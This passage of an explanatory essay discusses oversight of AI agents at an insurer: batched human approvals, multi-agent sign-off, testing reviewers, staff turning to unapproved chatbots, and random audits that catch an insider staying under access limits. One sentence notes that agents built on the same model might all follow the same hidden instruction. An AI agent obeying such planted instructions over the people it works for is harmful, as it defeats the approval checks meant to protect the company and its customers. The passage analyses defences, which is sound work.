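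Approvals should therefore be rare and easy to check. For example, a reviewer could make one decision about a batch of 400, with the exceptions listed first. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest letting several agents approve moderately risky actions, and adding a human for the riskiest. That leaves people with less to review, but agents built on the same model might all follow the same hidden instruction. The insurer could test its human reviewers by occasionally inserting a batch with an obvious error and counting how often they reject it. If they miss most of these, the insurer is relying almost entirely on its spending limits for protection.

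### Do tight limits push staff to unapproved tools?

A claims handler whose approved agent keeps stopping might paste the customer list into a chatbot at home, where none of the insurer's safeguards apply. Microsoft's survey of security leaders suggests that many employees already use unapproved agents, but it doesn't show that strict limits are the cause. Staff may also use them because their employer offers no approved ones. Verizon's finding that convenience is the most common motive for misuse gives more support to the objection that strict limits push staff towards unapproved tools, since it suggests that many people break rules to make their work easier.

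The insurer can include this risk in C. If needless stops drive some work into unapproved tools and each stop really costs $2,000 rather than $500, the threshold rises from about 1 percent to nearly 4 percent. Microsoft advises companies to offer secure alternatives as well as blocking unauthorised apps. Although Microsoft sells such alternatives, the advice is sensible because a ban with no usable substitute leaves the work undone. The insurer could also track how often each limit blocks legitimate tasks and loosen those that block the most.

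### The thief who stays within the limits

Suppose the claims handler normally opens 40 files a day, the limit is 60, and she starts copying ten extra files a day to sell. She never sets off an alarm, and after a year she has about 2,400 files. Google's researchers acknowledge that their detector can't catch someone who opens files relevant to her own work. Limits on damage won't expose her either, so the objection that a company can't ignore intent altogether is right in this case.

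Random checks help because they can catch her even if she is patient. Each month, the insurer could select 1 percent of file openings at random and ask which claim each one was for. If she makes 200 improper openings a month, the sample has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. She may have a good excuse ready, but even if the reviewer sees through only one excuse in ten, the chance of catching her is about 18 percent in a month and about 91 percent over a year. In a department of 100 claims handlers, this means 800 checks a month, or about 67 hours of work at five minutes each. A failed check would be a reason to investigate her, not to dismiss her, since she may have forgotten why she opened the file.

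Random checks do little against a thief who needs only one valuable document, because a 1 percent sample has a 1 percent chance of including it. The insurer could require a second person's approval before anyone opens any of the few files worth that much.
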